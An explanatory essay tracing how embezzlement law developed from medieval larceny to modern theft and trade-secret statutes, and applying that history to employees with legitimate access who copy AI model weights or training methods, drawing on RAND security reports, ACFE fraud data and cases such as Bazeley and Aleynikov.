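# Embezzlement as a precedent for the theft of AI model weights and trade secrets by employees with legitimate access

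## Embezzlement, model weights and trade secrets: the basic terms

Embezzlement is the crime of dishonestly keeping or using property that the offender already held lawfully in a position of trust. Bookkeepers, treasurers and bank tellers can commit it, and employers have spent generations learning to prevent and detect it. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) face a newer, similar problem. Their most valuable assets are files and ideas that staff need to do their jobs, and an employee who copies them for himself or for a competitor betrays the same sort of trust.

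A customer hands a bank teller $2,000 in cash to deposit. The teller writes a receipt, puts the notes in her bag and goes home. She did not have to break in or trick anyone to get the money, because taking in cash is her job. Her crime lies in conversion, which means treating another person's property as one's own, against the terms on which one holds it. Lawmakers created the separate offence of embezzlement for such cases because larceny, the older common-law theft offence, required taking property out of someone else's possession.

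Suppose an engineer at an AI company works on making a model run faster, and the company has cleared him to read the file that contains the model. He copies the file to his own drive. Like the teller, he had legitimate access, meaning permission to open or use an asset for the job. Security staff would call the copying exfiltration, which means moving data out of an organisation's systems without authority. In both cases the employer chose the person and granted the access, and could hardly have done business otherwise.

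By the next morning, the bank is missing $2,000. Its customer holds a receipt for that money, and sooner or later someone will compare the receipt with what the bank has. The AI company still has its file, and the model still works for its users. The company has lost exclusive control of the model, but checking its inventory won't reveal the loss.

Many of the usual controls against embezzlement work by exposing a shortage. Reconciliation compares two independent records of the same asset to find a difference, so it is of little use when a thief takes a copy and the original stays in place. Mandatory vacation requires staff in sensitive posts to stay away for a continuous period while others do their work, which can expose a shortage because hiding one often takes daily attention. Other controls limit what one person can do. Separation of duties divides a transaction so that no one person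 can authorise it, carry it out and record it. Dual control requires two people to act together before something sensitive can happen, and it can in principle guard a server as well as a vault. Computer security adds the egress limit, a cap on how much data can leave a system in a given time, and compartmentalization, which divides secrets so that each person knows only what the job requires.

### Model weights

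Model weights are the numbers learned in training, and anyone who has the file containing them can run the model. VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* described the weights of Anthropic's model Claude as a terabyte-sized file when the company had about 300 employees.

The value of the weights comes from what they cost to make. RAND (2024), an American research organisation that studied how developers could protect weights, pointed out that they combine everything expensive about a model: computing power, training data and the techniques of the people who built it. It cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids these costs but still needs computers to run the model, at a cost RAND put at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (roughly 750 words). He also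 needs to know the model's architecture, which he may be able to infer from the weights. Sella Nevo, the lead author of the RAND work, estimated in an 80,000 Hours interview, *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models*, that a thief would avoid spending at least hundreds of millions of dollars, and probably a lot more once talent and infrastructure are included. Newer models have long since overtaken the ones these figures describe, and RAND expected frontier models to keep growing.

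RAND listed five settings in which weights are in use: training, research on trained models, the company's internal use, the public service, and installations that other organisations run on their own machines. Somebody has to look after the weights in each setting, but most of this work does not require the freedom to read the whole file. A researcher who wants to see how a model answers a question needs the model to run, and a program can run it for her without giving her the weights. RAND therefore recommended using narrow software interfaces that make copying hard and storing the weights only on servers, never on laptops.

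RAND's experts disagreed about how far to cut the number of people with access to model weights. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless a company reduces the number aggressively, perhaps to the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. The leading developers do not appear to publish how many of their employees can read the weights, so outsiders cannot tell which view has prevailed.

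### Algorithmic insights and trade secrets

Weights are the product of a research programme, while algorithmic insights are the techniques and design know-how a company would need to build the next product. These insights make AI systems better or cheaper to train. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a second RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), divides them by the stage at which they apply. Some apply to training itself, such as a new architecture or a better way to clean data. Some apply after training, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's judgements of a model's answers to improve it. Others make a finished model faster or cheaper to run.

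Secret training methods are valuable because they save computation. Across language models from 2012 to 2023, better algorithms halved the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance about every eight months, a gain of roughly threefold each year. A developer who learns a rival's methods can apply them to every later model, whereas stolen weights give him one model, which he can use at once but which will become outdated. A thief without the computers, data and engineers to carry out a training recipe has little use for it, although he could sell it to someone who has them. Which asset is more valuable therefore depends on who steals it.

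Insights are also much harder to secure. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues find them in code on developers' hard drives, in documents, in collaboration tools and in the heads of researchers and executives. A single training method may exist in several of these places. Some insights take tens of thousands of lines of code to express, which protects them a little, but others fit into a few sentences. Even the most valuable insights can be short. Participants in the workshop behind the 2026 report said that an idea as important as the attention mechanism of the transformer, the architecture that modern language models are built on, could leak through a casual conversation at a party.

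More people also need to know these secrets. Researchers looking for improvements and engineers making the model more efficient need the details of its architecture. The company must share many techniques with operations and IT staff before it can use them. An engineer can memorise an architecture, unlike a terabyte of weights, and takes that knowledge along when changing jobs.

The 2026 report's experts worried a great deal about employees who unintentionally reveal information in conference talks or over dinner. These leaks are a security problem, but they aren't comparable to a teller's embezzlement, because embezzlement requires dishonesty.

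Much of this material can count as a trade secret, which is information that has value because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. Weights and unpublished training methods can qualify, but the transformer architecture cannot, because Google researchers published it in 2017. Trade secrets can also include information about hardware and infrastructure. The best-known prosecution in the field, of a former Google engineer, concerned files about chips and data centres. Because the owner must take reasonable steps to keep the information secret, legal protection depends partly on the company's own security practices.

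### RAND's scale of attackers and security levels

RAND's 2024 report on weights sorts attackers into five classes by "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, and matches each with a security level, SL1 to SL5, that lists the minimum measures a system would need. Insiders belong to OC3, along with criminal groups of about ten professionals with a budget of up to $1 million. Those groups start with no access to the organisation, while an insider has little money but a great deal of access. RAND grouped them because a robust defence against either costs about the same, even though the measures only partly overlap. SL3 is therefore the level that aims to stop insiders. SL2 leaves them out, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. The 2026 report extended the scale to insights, and a developer may reasonably choose a higher level for its weights than for its insights.

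| Attacker class | Typical attacker | Resources for one operation | Level that aims to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | SL1 |
| OC2 | Professional hackers seizing an opportunity | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | SL2 |
| OC3 | Criminal syndicates; insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million; insiders have far less money but real access | SL3 |
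| OC4 | Leading state-backed groups | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million | SL4 |
| OC5 | Top-priority operations of the most capable states | 1,000 people, years, up to $1 billion | SL5 |

The scale rests on expert judgement. RAND interviewed 32 specialists for the 2024 report, and 20 took part in the 2026 study. Nobody has compared the number of thefts at companies that meet SL3 with the number at companies that do not. It is also unclear who counts as an insider. A disgruntled employee acting alone fits OC3 well, but one planted by a foreign intelligence service has the backing of a state. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues do not introduce the main structural defence against a planted employee until level 4, where cryptographic barriers keep any one person from collecting a complete set of insights.

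Their definition of theft resembles embezzlement in that it depends on what a person did with the material, even if he had legitimate access to it. An insider who passes insights to an unauthorised party acts "without authorization", much as the teller lawfully holds money and then uses it wrongfully. This is a working definition for security planning, however, and a court may read "authorization" in a statute more narrowly.

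### What the evidence on embezzlement consists of

Research on theft by employees of AI companies is new and has few cases to draw on, while research on employees who steal money has many. The largest collection of those cases comes from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional organisation of fraud investigators with more than 95,000 members, which has published its findings since 1996. The latest edition, ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories, with combined losses of more than $3.4 billion. The median case cost the employer $104,000 and went undetected for 12 months.

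The ACFE study covers occupational fraud, which means using one's job to enrich oneself by misusing the employer's assets. This is broader than embezzlement. The closest category is "asset misappropriation", in which an employee steals or misuses the employer's resources. It occurred in 90% of cases and includes skimmed cash, false invoices and padded expense claims, regardless of which offence a prosecutor might have charged. It also includes some theft of information, because ACFE counts the misuse of confidential customer data under noncash assets, along with stolen inventory. The study does not separate the two, so readers cannot derive a figure for copied files from it.

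The data come from an online survey that ACFE ran from July to September 2025. ACFE asked each examiner to describe the single largest occupational fraud they had investigated since January 2024. The investigation had to be complete, and the examiner had to be reasonably sure who had committed the fraud. ACFE received 10,276 responses, of which 2,402 were usable.

These rules affect how representative the data are. Examiners choose whether to take part, and those who do report only their biggest case, even though 29% of respondents had investigated more than 20 frauds in the previous two years. The typical loss in the study is therefore probably larger than the typical loss overall. The data also include only frauds that someone found and solved, so they omit thefts by employees no one suspected and schemes that an employer noticed but could not attribute to anyone. ACFE's widely quoted statement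 that organisations lose 5% of revenue to fraud each year is an estimate by the same examiners, and no one has measured the actual share.

ACFE describes its comparisons between employers with and without a given control as associations. For example, victims with a written code of conduct had a median loss of $100,000, against $200,000 for those without one, but a code alone is unlikely to halve what people steal. Among organisations with at least 100 employees, 95% had a code, compared with 57% of smaller ones. The larger organisations were also far more likely to have an internal audit department (92% against 38%) and a hotline for tips (85% against 24%). Employers with a code therefore tend to be larger and have other controls, and the survey cannot be used to separate the effects of these differences. The same caution applies to every control in the study, including those that look most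 promising for AI companies.

In ACFE's breakdown of losses by the perpetrator's department, only 15 of about 1,900 cases involve someone in research and development, compared with 259 in accounting and 276 in operations. The study therefore gives a good picture of how people steal from a company's accounts, but very little evidence of how people in a laboratory behave.

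## How the law came to punish people who keep property entrusted to them

Before 1799 an English court would have had to acquit the teller who took home her customer's $2,000, because larceny required a taking and she already held the notes when she decided to keep them. Dalton, in the 1690 edition of *The Country Justice*, a handbook for magistrates, traced this rule to the time of Glanvill, a twelfth-century legal writer, when nobody committed theft if he had first received the thing from its owner. Dalton added that by his own time it might be a felony, because judges and Parliament had made exceptions.

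A person could hold a thing without possessing it in law. A guest drinking from a tavern's cup or a butler polishing his master's silver had only what lawyers called custody, because the owner still controlled the object. Since the tavern-keeper still possessed the cup, a guest who walked off with it took it from him and committed larceny. A carrier did have possession, because the merchant handed over his goods and had no control over them until they arrived. This arrangement is a bailment, and the carrier is a bailee. The Australian criminal lawyer Alex Steel (2018), in *Fraudulent Conversion*, gives its three elements: the owner delivers a specific thing, it remains his property, and the other person must return it or pass it on as instructed. A bailee who sold the goods on the road did not commit larceny, because he already possessed them and so did not take them from anyone.

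An engineer who opens a weights file on his employer's server is more like the butler than the carrier, because the file stays under the company's control. If judges under the old rules could have treated a copied file as goods, they might have convicted him of larceny.

### The Carrier's Case and the statute of 1529

In 1473 the king's judges considered the case of a carrier who had agreed to take a foreign merchant's bales to Southampton. He carried them somewhere else, broke them open and took the contents. The dispute was over the recovered goods, which the sheriff of London claimed for the king as stolen property.

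Weinreb's *Manifest Criminality, Criminal Intent, and the "Metamorphosis of Larceny"* (1980) reviews the surviving opinions of eight men. Seven thought the carrier was a felon, and five of the eight treated his intent as the critical issue. The Chancellor's recorded opinion was that felony depends on intent, whether or not the man had possession. Chief Justice Bryan disagreed, arguing that a man who has goods by lawful delivery cannot afterwards steal them. Justice Choke accepted Bryan's principle but reasoned that the merchant had delivered only the bales, not their contents, so the carrier took the contents without permission when he opened them. On the same reasoning, a carrier who sold a whole cask of wine committed no felony, but one who drew off twenty pints did.

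Choke's argument became the rule of "breaking bulk", which lasted almost four centuries and puzzled lawyers. Weinreb quotes John Kelyng, whose reports of criminal cases appeared in 1708, wondering why selling the whole cask should not be a felony as well. Steel points out that the rule also could not apply to property that did not come in a package, such as a horse.

The law on servants was also unclear. At a conference in 1488, judges discussed whether it was a felony for a shepherd to take the sheep in his charge or a butler to take the silver. One judge recalled a butler who had been hanged for it. Bryan, still Chief Justice, answered that a man cannot take by force what is already in his keeping, and the others seem to have agreed. Parliament settled part of the question in 1529 by making it a felony for a servant to embezzle money or goods that his master had given him to keep. The statute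 exempted apprentices and anyone under eighteen.

The 1529 statute also did not apply to money that a servant received from a third person on his master's account, according to *Embezzlement* (2016), a chapter of the English textbook *Kenny's Outlines of Criminal Law*. This omission may have seemed minor in 1529, but by the end of the eighteenth century London had banks whose clerks spent most of the day receiving money for their employers.

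### Bazeley's £100 note

Joseph Bazeley was the principal teller at the London bank of Esdaile and Hammett. He received and paid out money at the counter, and at the end of each day he reconciled all the tellers' books and drawers. The bank therefore relied on him to notice missing money, including any he took himself.

According to *The King v. Bazeley*, a StudyBuddy Pro summary for law students, a grocer named William Gilbert sent his servant to the bank on 18 January 1799 to deposit £137, £122 of it in banknotes and the rest in cash. Bazeley took the money and put a £100 note in his pocket instead of his drawer. He was also treasurer of the Ding Dong Mining Company, and later that day he used the note to pay a £100 bill he had accepted on the company's account.

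PastPaperHero's *Rex v. Bazeley, 2 Leach 835, 168 Eng. Rep. 517 (K.B. 1799)*, another study summary, records that Bazeley had Gilbert's account credited in the bank's books, so Gilbert lost nothing. The bank now owed him £137 but had only £37 of his deposit.

Larceny required taking property from someone else's possession, and the judges found no one from whom Bazeley had taken the note in this sense. Gilbert's servant had handed it over willingly, intending it for the bank. The bank had received it only through Bazeley, and the judges regarded him as the note's possessor until he put it in the drawer, so he had not taken it from the bank. If he had put the note in the drawer and taken it out a minute later, he would have committed larceny. The 1529 statute did not apply because the note had come to him from a customer and not from his employer. The judges therefore decided that neither the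 common law nor any statute in force covered what he had done.

The reasoning was also inconsistent with the civil law. According to the chapter in Kenny's textbook, a master could sue a stranger who interfered with goods still in his servant's hands, because the civil courts treated the master as possessing them for that purpose. The bank could therefore have sued a pickpocket who took the note from its teller, even though the criminal law did not treat the bank as possessing the note when the teller kept it.

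Parliament passed an Embezzlement Act later that year. Its main provision, reprinted in *Embezzlement*, a section of an American criminal law textbook, applied to any servant or clerk who, by virtue of his employment, received money or valuables for his employer and then fraudulently embezzled, hid or made away with them. Parliament left the definition of theft unchanged but provided that such a person should "be deemed to have feloniously stolen the same", even though the employer had possessed the property only through him.

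The courts nevertheless required prosecutors to charge embezzlement and larceny as separate crimes. A clerk charged with embezzlement could be acquitted if the evidence showed that the money had been in the till before he took it, and a clerk charged with larceny could be acquitted if he had taken the money before it reached the till. Parliament did not end these acquittals until the 1850s.

### Brokers, bailees and trustees

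The 1799 Act covered only clerks and servants. About twelve years later, Sir Thomas Plumer gave his stockbroker, Walsh, a cheque for £22,200 to invest in Exchequer bills, a form of government debt. Walsh cashed it and spent a large part of the money on himself. He went free because the Act did not cover brokers, who were not servants. Parliament responded in 1812 with an Act covering bankers, merchants, brokers, attorneys and other agents.

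Ordinary bailees remained under the rule of 1473. According to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, the Attorney General told the House of Commons in April 1856 that a watchmaker who kept a customer's whole watch faced only a civil claim, but one who kept just the case was guilty of larceny. He also said that a man who hired a horse to ride from London to York and decided halfway to sell it had committed no crime, unless someone could show that he had planned the sale when he hired it. The Attorney General did not think it mattered when the man had decided to sell. An Act of 1857 extended the criminal law to bailees and to trustees under written trusts.

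The Larceny Act 1861 brought these piecemeal changes together. Section 3, as published in the Irish Statute Book's *Larceny Act, 1861*, made it larceny for a bailee to take or convert property fraudulently, "although he shall not break bulk or otherwise determine the bailment". That clause ended Choke's distinction between the cask and the twenty pints. Section 76, in the same text, covered bankers, merchants, brokers, attorneys and agents who held property for safe custody. Both sections applied whether the offender converted the property for his own benefit or someone else's, so an agent who passed it to a friend or a rival firm was equally guilty.

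Even then, Parliament's statutes covered only the kinds of people they named, which left out some dishonest holders. The acting treasurer of a missionary society converted funds that he should have banked or invested, and escaped because he was not a bailee of the particular coins. A rent collector named Slattery escaped in Australia in 1905. He was supposed to pay the rents into his own bank account, deduct the costs of maintaining the houses and send the landlord the balance every three months, but he never sent it. The High Court of Australia held that he was a debtor and not a bailee, because nobody had required him to keep the actual coins and notes. Steel reports that the New South Wales parliament wrote a new offence in direct response.

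### One offence of theft

England stopped adding to its list of offences with the Theft Act 1968. The Act defines theft as dishonestly appropriating something that belongs to someone else, intending to deprive the owner of it permanently. Appropriation includes coming by a thing innocently and then keeping it or dealing with it as if one owned it, so the Act covers Bazeley, the carrier and the pickpocket. Steel's *Taking Possession* (2008) quotes the reform committee, which thought that all the old offences shared one important element, treating another person's property as one's own. The committee wanted courts to concentrate on what the accused had dishonestly achieved and to disregard whether he had done it by taking.

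The American Law Institute, a body of lawyers that drafts model legislation, had published a similar scheme in its Model Penal Code of 1962. The code defines the basic form of theft as unlawfully taking another's movable property, or exercising unlawful control over it, with the purpose of depriving him of it. The words about control cover the employee who already has the property. The code also treats theft as a single offence, so a prosecutor who has proved the dishonesty cannot lose merely for charging it under the wrong name. Many American states have adopted some version of this scheme.

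Section 641 of the United States federal criminal code still uses the older word, punishing anyone who embezzles, steals, purloins or knowingly converts money, records or other things of value belonging to the government. Congress did not define "embezzles", so courts rely on *Moore v. United States*, an 1895 Supreme Court decision that defined embezzlement as the fraudulent appropriation of property by a person to whom it has been entrusted, or into whose hands it has lawfully come. Moore worked at the post office in Mobile, Alabama, and was accused of embezzling about $1,650. The Court threw out his conviction because the indictment did not state that the money had reached him through his job.

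State laws vary, since legislatures wrote them one at a time. Combining the American textbook's account with the definition in *Moore*, a prosecutor usually has to prove that:

- the property belonged to someone other than the defendant;
- the defendant came into possession of it lawfully;
- he did so because the owner, or someone acting for the owner, entrusted it to him (most statutes include this, though not all);
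- he converted it;
- he acted fraudulently, intending to deprive the owner.

Conversion replaced taking as an element of the offence, and it is easier to prove against an insider. In *Rogers v Arnott*, an English case of 1960, a man borrowed his flatmate's tape recorder and tried to sell it to an undercover police officer. He argued that he could not be guilty of a mere attempt because he had already completed the conversion. The court agreed that the conversion was complete as soon as he offered the machine for sale, and it dismissed the prosecutor's appeal on the attempt charge. The judge observed that a bailee could face prosecution even if the owner got the article back intact. The US Supreme Court also took a broad view in *Morissette v. United States* (1952), saying that conversion can include using property beyond the limits on which one holds it. Neither court had to decide whether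 a copy of information is property, which it must be before anyone can convert it.

### Testing the general lesson

Between 1799 and 1861, legislators gradually shifted the test from how an offender had got the property to the terms on which he held it. At common law, the guilt of a rider who sold a hired horse depended on his intent when he took it. After 1857, it was enough that he had hired the horse and then sold it as his own.

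How the property arrived still matters in American embezzlement law because the prosecutor must connect the money with the job, as the post office prosecution shows. Attention to the terms of an arrangement could also favour the defendant. Slattery went free because the court examined his arrangement with the landlord and found that he owed a sum of money and held no particular thing. A loosely worded arrangement can therefore defeat a prosecution, as the old rule about possession did.

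Modern English law has gone further, and the terms on which an owner hands over property may now hardly matter. The House of Lords has held that a person can appropriate property even if the owner freely hands it over. Steel cites the Law Commission, the government's law reform body, which noted that a shopper who picks out a newspaper to buy has already committed every element of theft except dishonesty. Steel considers this broad view of appropriation a mistake. He would limit theft to taking a thing out of another's possession, which carries a risk of violence if the victim interrupts. Employees, bailees and trustees would fall under separate offences based on breach of trust. The Fraud Act 2006 created an offence of that kind in England, which punishes dishonest abuse of a position with intent to make a gain or cause a loss. An employee can commit it without appropriating any specific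 item of property.

### Whether the gap was deliberate

Perhaps nobody noticed how much a dishonest employee could get away with until Bazeley got away with it. Or judges may have known and thought it was the employer's problem, on the argument that people need the law to protect them from strangers who use force but can protect themselves from betrayal by being careful whom they trust. Such care was easier for a farmer with two servants than for a bank with a counter open to the public.

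According to Steel, the courts held that victims of deceit had largely their own carelessness to blame and could bring a civil claim. His example, however, is a 1761 judgment about cheating in trade, which is weak evidence of how the courts saw masters and servants. George Fletcher, an American criminal law scholar, offers a broader theory. He argues that early larceny law punished conduct that any bystander could recognise as theft, and left dishonesty between people who had chosen to deal with each other as a private matter. Steel uses the theory without vouching for its history. Weinreb rejects the history outright, and the Carrier's Case supports him, since most of the men who discussed it considered the carrier's intent and wanted to call him a felon. Scholars also disagree about whether larceny protected possession. Brickey (1980), in *The Jurisprudence of Larceny*, argues that it protected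 ownership.

A more practical explanation, given in the American textbook, is that judges had already stretched larceny a long way and were unwilling to stretch it so far that dishonest employees faced the death penalty. Employers could also sue. Bazeley plainly owed the bank £100, and a creditor in 1799 could have a debtor arrested before trial and, after winning, keep him in prison until he paid.

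Parliament's actions suggest that it had no settled policy of making employers bear the risk. Well before 1799 it had passed special Acts against theft by servants of the Bank of England and the Post Office, and others against tailors and weavers who took their employers' materials. After the judges let Bazeley go, it passed a general Act in less than a year. The gap in the law that allowed his release seems to have been an accident, left because Parliament had legislated trade by trade and nobody had reconsidered the underlying medieval rule.

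Parliament hesitated longer over trustees, and its reasons are on record. In the 1856 debate one member, Bowyer, warned that trustees performed "a most thankless office" and that the threat of prosecution would alarm them. Another, Malins, said that most breaches of trust came from mistakes or from a wish to oblige the family. The Attorney General replied that he had drafted the bill with that danger in mind. The offences that followed required fraud or dishonesty, which protected a trustee who had made an honest mistake.

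## How the law treats an employee who copies files that he is allowed to open

An employee who copies a file leaves the original with his employer, and the statutes that followed Bazeley's case did not cover this. They punished people who kept money, goods or documents, on the assumption that the owner no longer had them. In the 1960s and 1970s, courts began to see defendants who had only made copies. Lawmakers created new offences, often in response to a single case, as they had done for clerks, brokers and bailees.

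### Oxford v Moss and information as property

In *Oxford v Moss*, a civil engineering student got hold of the paper for his coming exam, read it and put it back. Prosecutors could not show that he meant to keep the paper for good, so they charged him with stealing the confidential information in it. A magistrate dismissed the charge, and the High Court upheld the dismissal. The judges held that confidentiality was a right over property, not property that anyone could steal. *Stop thief*, an article by the British law firm Macfarlanes, still treats the case as good authority more than 40 years later.

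The judges in that case barely explained themselves. The Court of Appeal gave a fuller explanation in January 2026, in *R v Andrew Lakeman*. Lakeman worked for Jagex, the company behind the online game Old School RuneScape. Prosecutors allege that he got into 68 players' accounts, took about 705 billion gold pieces, the game's currency, and sold them outside the game, where they were worth £543,123. His lawyers argued that gold pieces are not property and so could not be stolen. The court disagreed and had to explain how gold pieces differ from exam questions. It reasoned that knowledge exists in people's heads whether or not anyone writes it down, and a person who passes it on still has it, whereas a gold piece is in one player's account at a time, and a player who loses it cannot spend it.

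Nobody can memorize a terabyte of model weights, so the court's point about knowledge does not obviously exclude them from being property. But an engineer who copies the file leaves the company's own copy as useful as before. The Court of Appeal remarked that the data behind a gold piece, as distinct from the gold piece itself, can exist on a second computer without anyone losing the use of it, and that any value it has as data depends on intellectual property law. Even if a prosecutor persuaded a court that weights are property, he would still have to prove an intention to deprive the owner permanently, which the engineer does not have.

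Courts elsewhere have sometimes treated digital files as property. In 2015 the Supreme Court of New Zealand heard the case of a bar worker who had copied security footage of a visiting England rugby player onto a USB stick and tried to sell it. The court held that the files were property because they were identifiable, valuable and transferable and took up physical space on a storage device. However, the charge was dishonest use of a computer, and the English judges in Lakeman's case found that the decision did not help them interpret their own theft statute.

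### Aleynikov and the trading code

Sergey Aleynikov was a programmer at Goldman Sachs, where he worked on software for high-frequency trading, the buying and selling of securities in fractions of a second. He had complete access to the source code because his job was to check it out, change it and merge his changes with other people's. His confidentiality agreement barred him from taking any of it away. In April 2009, when Goldman was paying him $400,000 a year, he accepted a job for more than $1 million a year at Teza Technologies, a Chicago start-up that had no trading system yet.

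On his last day, he encrypted more than 500,000 lines of code and uploaded them to a server in Germany. Goldman blocked most websites of that kind but had overlooked this one. He then deleted the encryption program and erased the copying commands from his computer's history. Goldman's security staff noticed the transfers later that month and recovered the commands from a backup. The FBI arrested him on 3 July, as he returned from visiting Teza with some of the code on his laptop and a flash drive.

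Federal prosecutors brought three charges against Aleynikov. The trial judge dismissed the one for computer misuse because Goldman had authorised him to use the computer. A jury convicted him of the other two, and the judge sentenced him to 97 months in prison. In February 2012 the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, reversed both convictions. It gave its reasons two months later in *United States v. Aleynikov* (2012).

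One conviction was under the National Stolen Property Act, which forbids moving stolen "goods, wares, merchandise, securities or money" worth at least $5,000 across state lines. The court held that the property must already be a good when it is stolen. Aleynikov took only code in electronic form, and saving it on a flash drive afterwards did not turn it into stolen goods. He had not taken physical control of anything or deprived Goldman of the use of its code. The court distinguished its 1966 decision in *United States v. Bottone*, in which the defendants carried photocopies of a drug company's manufacturing instructions across a state border, because paper copies were goods. The 1966 judges had added that the Act would presumably not cover a formula "carried away in the recesses of a thievish mind".

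In *United States v. Agrawal*, the Second Circuit upheld the convictions of another code thief, Samarth Agrawal. He had printed the code on paper, which explains why his stolen-property conviction survived. Printing cannot explain why his conviction for trade-secret theft also survived, because the definition of a trade secret covers intangible information. *Printing Hard Copies of Stolen Source Code* (2013), a comment on the two cases by the law firm Orrick, is therefore wrong to attribute the whole difference between them to the printing.

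Aleynikov's other conviction was for trade-secret theft under the Economic Espionage Act of 1996. At the time, the secret had to relate to a product "produced for or placed in" interstate or foreign commerce. Prosecutors argued that Goldman had built its system to trade on national markets, and the trial judge agreed. The appeals court read the words as covering only products already on the market and products being prepared for it, such as prototypes. Goldman never meant to sell or license its system, since its profits depended on nobody else having it. The Act therefore did not protect secrets about a product that its owner kept entirely to itself. On that reading, an AI company's public chatbot would have had better protection than a research model that it never planned to release.

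### Congress and New York respond

Judge Calabresi joined the decision but doubted that Congress had meant to exempt conduct like Aleynikov's, and he hoped it would say so. Congress changed the law within nine months, and since December 2012 the secret has only had to relate to "a product or service used in or intended for use in" commerce. This wording easily covers weights behind a service that customers pay for. It should also cover a model that a company uses only internally to build its products, although a defence lawyer could argue that it doesn't cover an experiment with no planned use.

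The change came too late for Aleynikov's federal case. New York prosecutors had already charged him, in September 2012, under a state law against the unlawful use of secret scientific material. The state had passed that law in 1967, 45 years before the federal court faced the same problem, because of the photocopying in *Bottone*. The commission that drafted it pointed out that stealing the blueprints of a secret process was larceny, but photographing them and leaving them in place was not.

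The state offence is making a "tangible reproduction or representation" of the material with intent to appropriate its use. A jury convicted Aleynikov on one count in 2015. The trial judge set the verdict aside, reasoning that code inside a computer is not tangible, but an intermediate court reinstated it. The state's highest court, the New York Court of Appeals, unanimously upheld the conviction in *People v. Aleynikov* (2018). It said that only the copy had to be tangible, and that a copy on a hard drive is tangible because it takes up physical space. By the same reasoning, someone who only memorised the code would not commit the offence.

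Aleynikov also argued that he could not have appropriated the code, because Goldman still had it. The court answered that New York law defines appropriating and depriving separately. A person appropriates property if he means to control it permanently, and Aleynikov conceded that he had meant to keep his copy. The statute also refers to appropriating the *use* of the material, which a person can do while the owner goes on using it. The statute avoided the centuries-old legal argument over the meaning of taking by making the copying itself the crime. In October 2019, more than ten years after the upload, the New York Appellate Division affirmed a sentence of time served in *People v. Aleynikov* (2019).

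### Trade-secret theft and economic espionage

Most American prosecutions of someone like the engineer would now rely on section 1832 of the federal criminal code, the trade-secret provision of the Economic Espionage Act. As the U.S. Code's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure* prints it, a prosecutor has to prove that:

- the information was a trade secret;
- it concerned a product or service that plays a part, or is meant to play one, in trade between states or with other countries;
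- the defendant knowingly stole it, or copied, uploaded or passed it on without authorization, or received it knowing that someone had stolen it;
- he intended to convert it to the economic benefit of someone other than the owner;
- he intended the offence to injure the owner, or knew that it would.

The section's "intent to convert" a trade secret must mean an intent to exploit the secret as if it were one's own. Congress took the word "convert" from the older law of property. The Congressional Research Service's *Stealing Trade Secrets and Economic Espionage* (2024), a guide for members of Congress, quotes a dictionary definition under which conversion deprives the owner of the use and possession of his property. Under that definition, the section would hardly ever apply to copying and photographing, which it lists by name.

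"Without authorization" describes the copying, so an engineer who was allowed to open the file can still copy it without authorization.

It is enough for the prosecutor to show that the thief knew to a practical certainty that the owner would suffer some disadvantage, even if the owner lost nothing and the thief earned nothing. Section 1832 applies only if the thief intended an economic benefit for himself or someone else. An employee who posted weights online out of conviction could argue that he intended no such benefit, though prosecutors could answer that he knew other companies would profit. Lawyers disagree about whether the thief must know that the material is a trade secret or only that it is proprietary. The Department of Justice holds that he need not know the statutory definition.

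Section 1831, on economic espionage, carries a maximum penalty of 15 years instead of 10. The prosecutor must show that the defendant intended or knew that the offence would benefit a foreign government, or a body or agent that such a government controls. He need not prove an intended economic benefit, an injury to the owner or a link to commerce. The link to a government is hard to prove, and a foreign employer or foreign investors are not enough to establish it. A federal judge acquitted the former Google engineer Linwei Ding of economic espionage for lack of such proof (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge*, 2026).

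The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets owners of trade secrets sue for misappropriation themselves. They must show that they had a trade secret connected with commerce and that the defendant acquired it by improper means, or disclosed or used it without consent. Improper means include breaching a duty to maintain secrecy or persuading someone else to breach one, so the Act also covers a rival company that knowingly takes in the stolen file. Owners do not have to prove that the defendant intended to injure them, and, as in other civil cases, they have to show only that their claims are more likely true than not.

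### The owner's duty to protect the secret

Both the criminal and the civil claims require a trade secret, and under the U.S. Code information qualifies as one only if its owner has "taken reasonable measures" to keep it secret. If the owner has not, copying the information is not theft of a trade secret, even if the employee acted dishonestly.

A prosecutor in an embezzlement case does not have to prove that the victim took care to protect its property. A teller who kept a bank's money could not defend himself by showing that the bank never counted its tills and hired tellers without references. Trade-secret law does require some care from the owner, and so retains some of the older attitude that people who deal with dishonest partners should look after themselves. Blame is not the only reason for the requirement. A banknote is plainly the bank's whether or not anyone guards it, but the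 effort to keep a method secret may be the only thing that separates it from general knowledge in the trade.

The standard for protecting a trade secret is not especially high. In one ruling collected by the Congressional Research Service, the court listed measures such as telling employees that a trade secret exists, limiting access to those who need to know and controlling entry to the plant. Courts also consider whether there was a confidentiality agreement. In a case about Goodyear's tyre-making machines, the company had fenced its factory, required visitors to pass a checkpoint and had them sign confidentiality agreements. The court said that a company need not keep its own staff "in the dark" about machines they need to do their work. This ruling helps AI companies, because researchers need to know a model's design to improve it.

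Loose controls still give the defence an argument. Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026) reported that Ding's lawyers argued at his trial in January 2026 that more than 160,000 Google employees could open many of the files he had copied, that some bore no confidentiality notice, and that the company's system of labels made no sense. The Ninth Circuit's *Trade Secret—Defined*, a model instruction for juries in California and other western states, includes reasonable measures to protect secrecy in its definition, so jurors have to consider the employer's conduct as well as the defendant's.

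Weights can meet this test more easily than most secrets because they sit in a known set of files, and a company can restrict who reads them, log each access and label them clearly. A court would not require RAND's SL3, since measures can be reasonable without being likely to stop an insider. But if hundreds of people could copy the weights to their laptops without leaving a record, the defence could fairly argue that the company had not treated the weights as secret. A company that publishes a model's weights gives up trade-secret protection for them.

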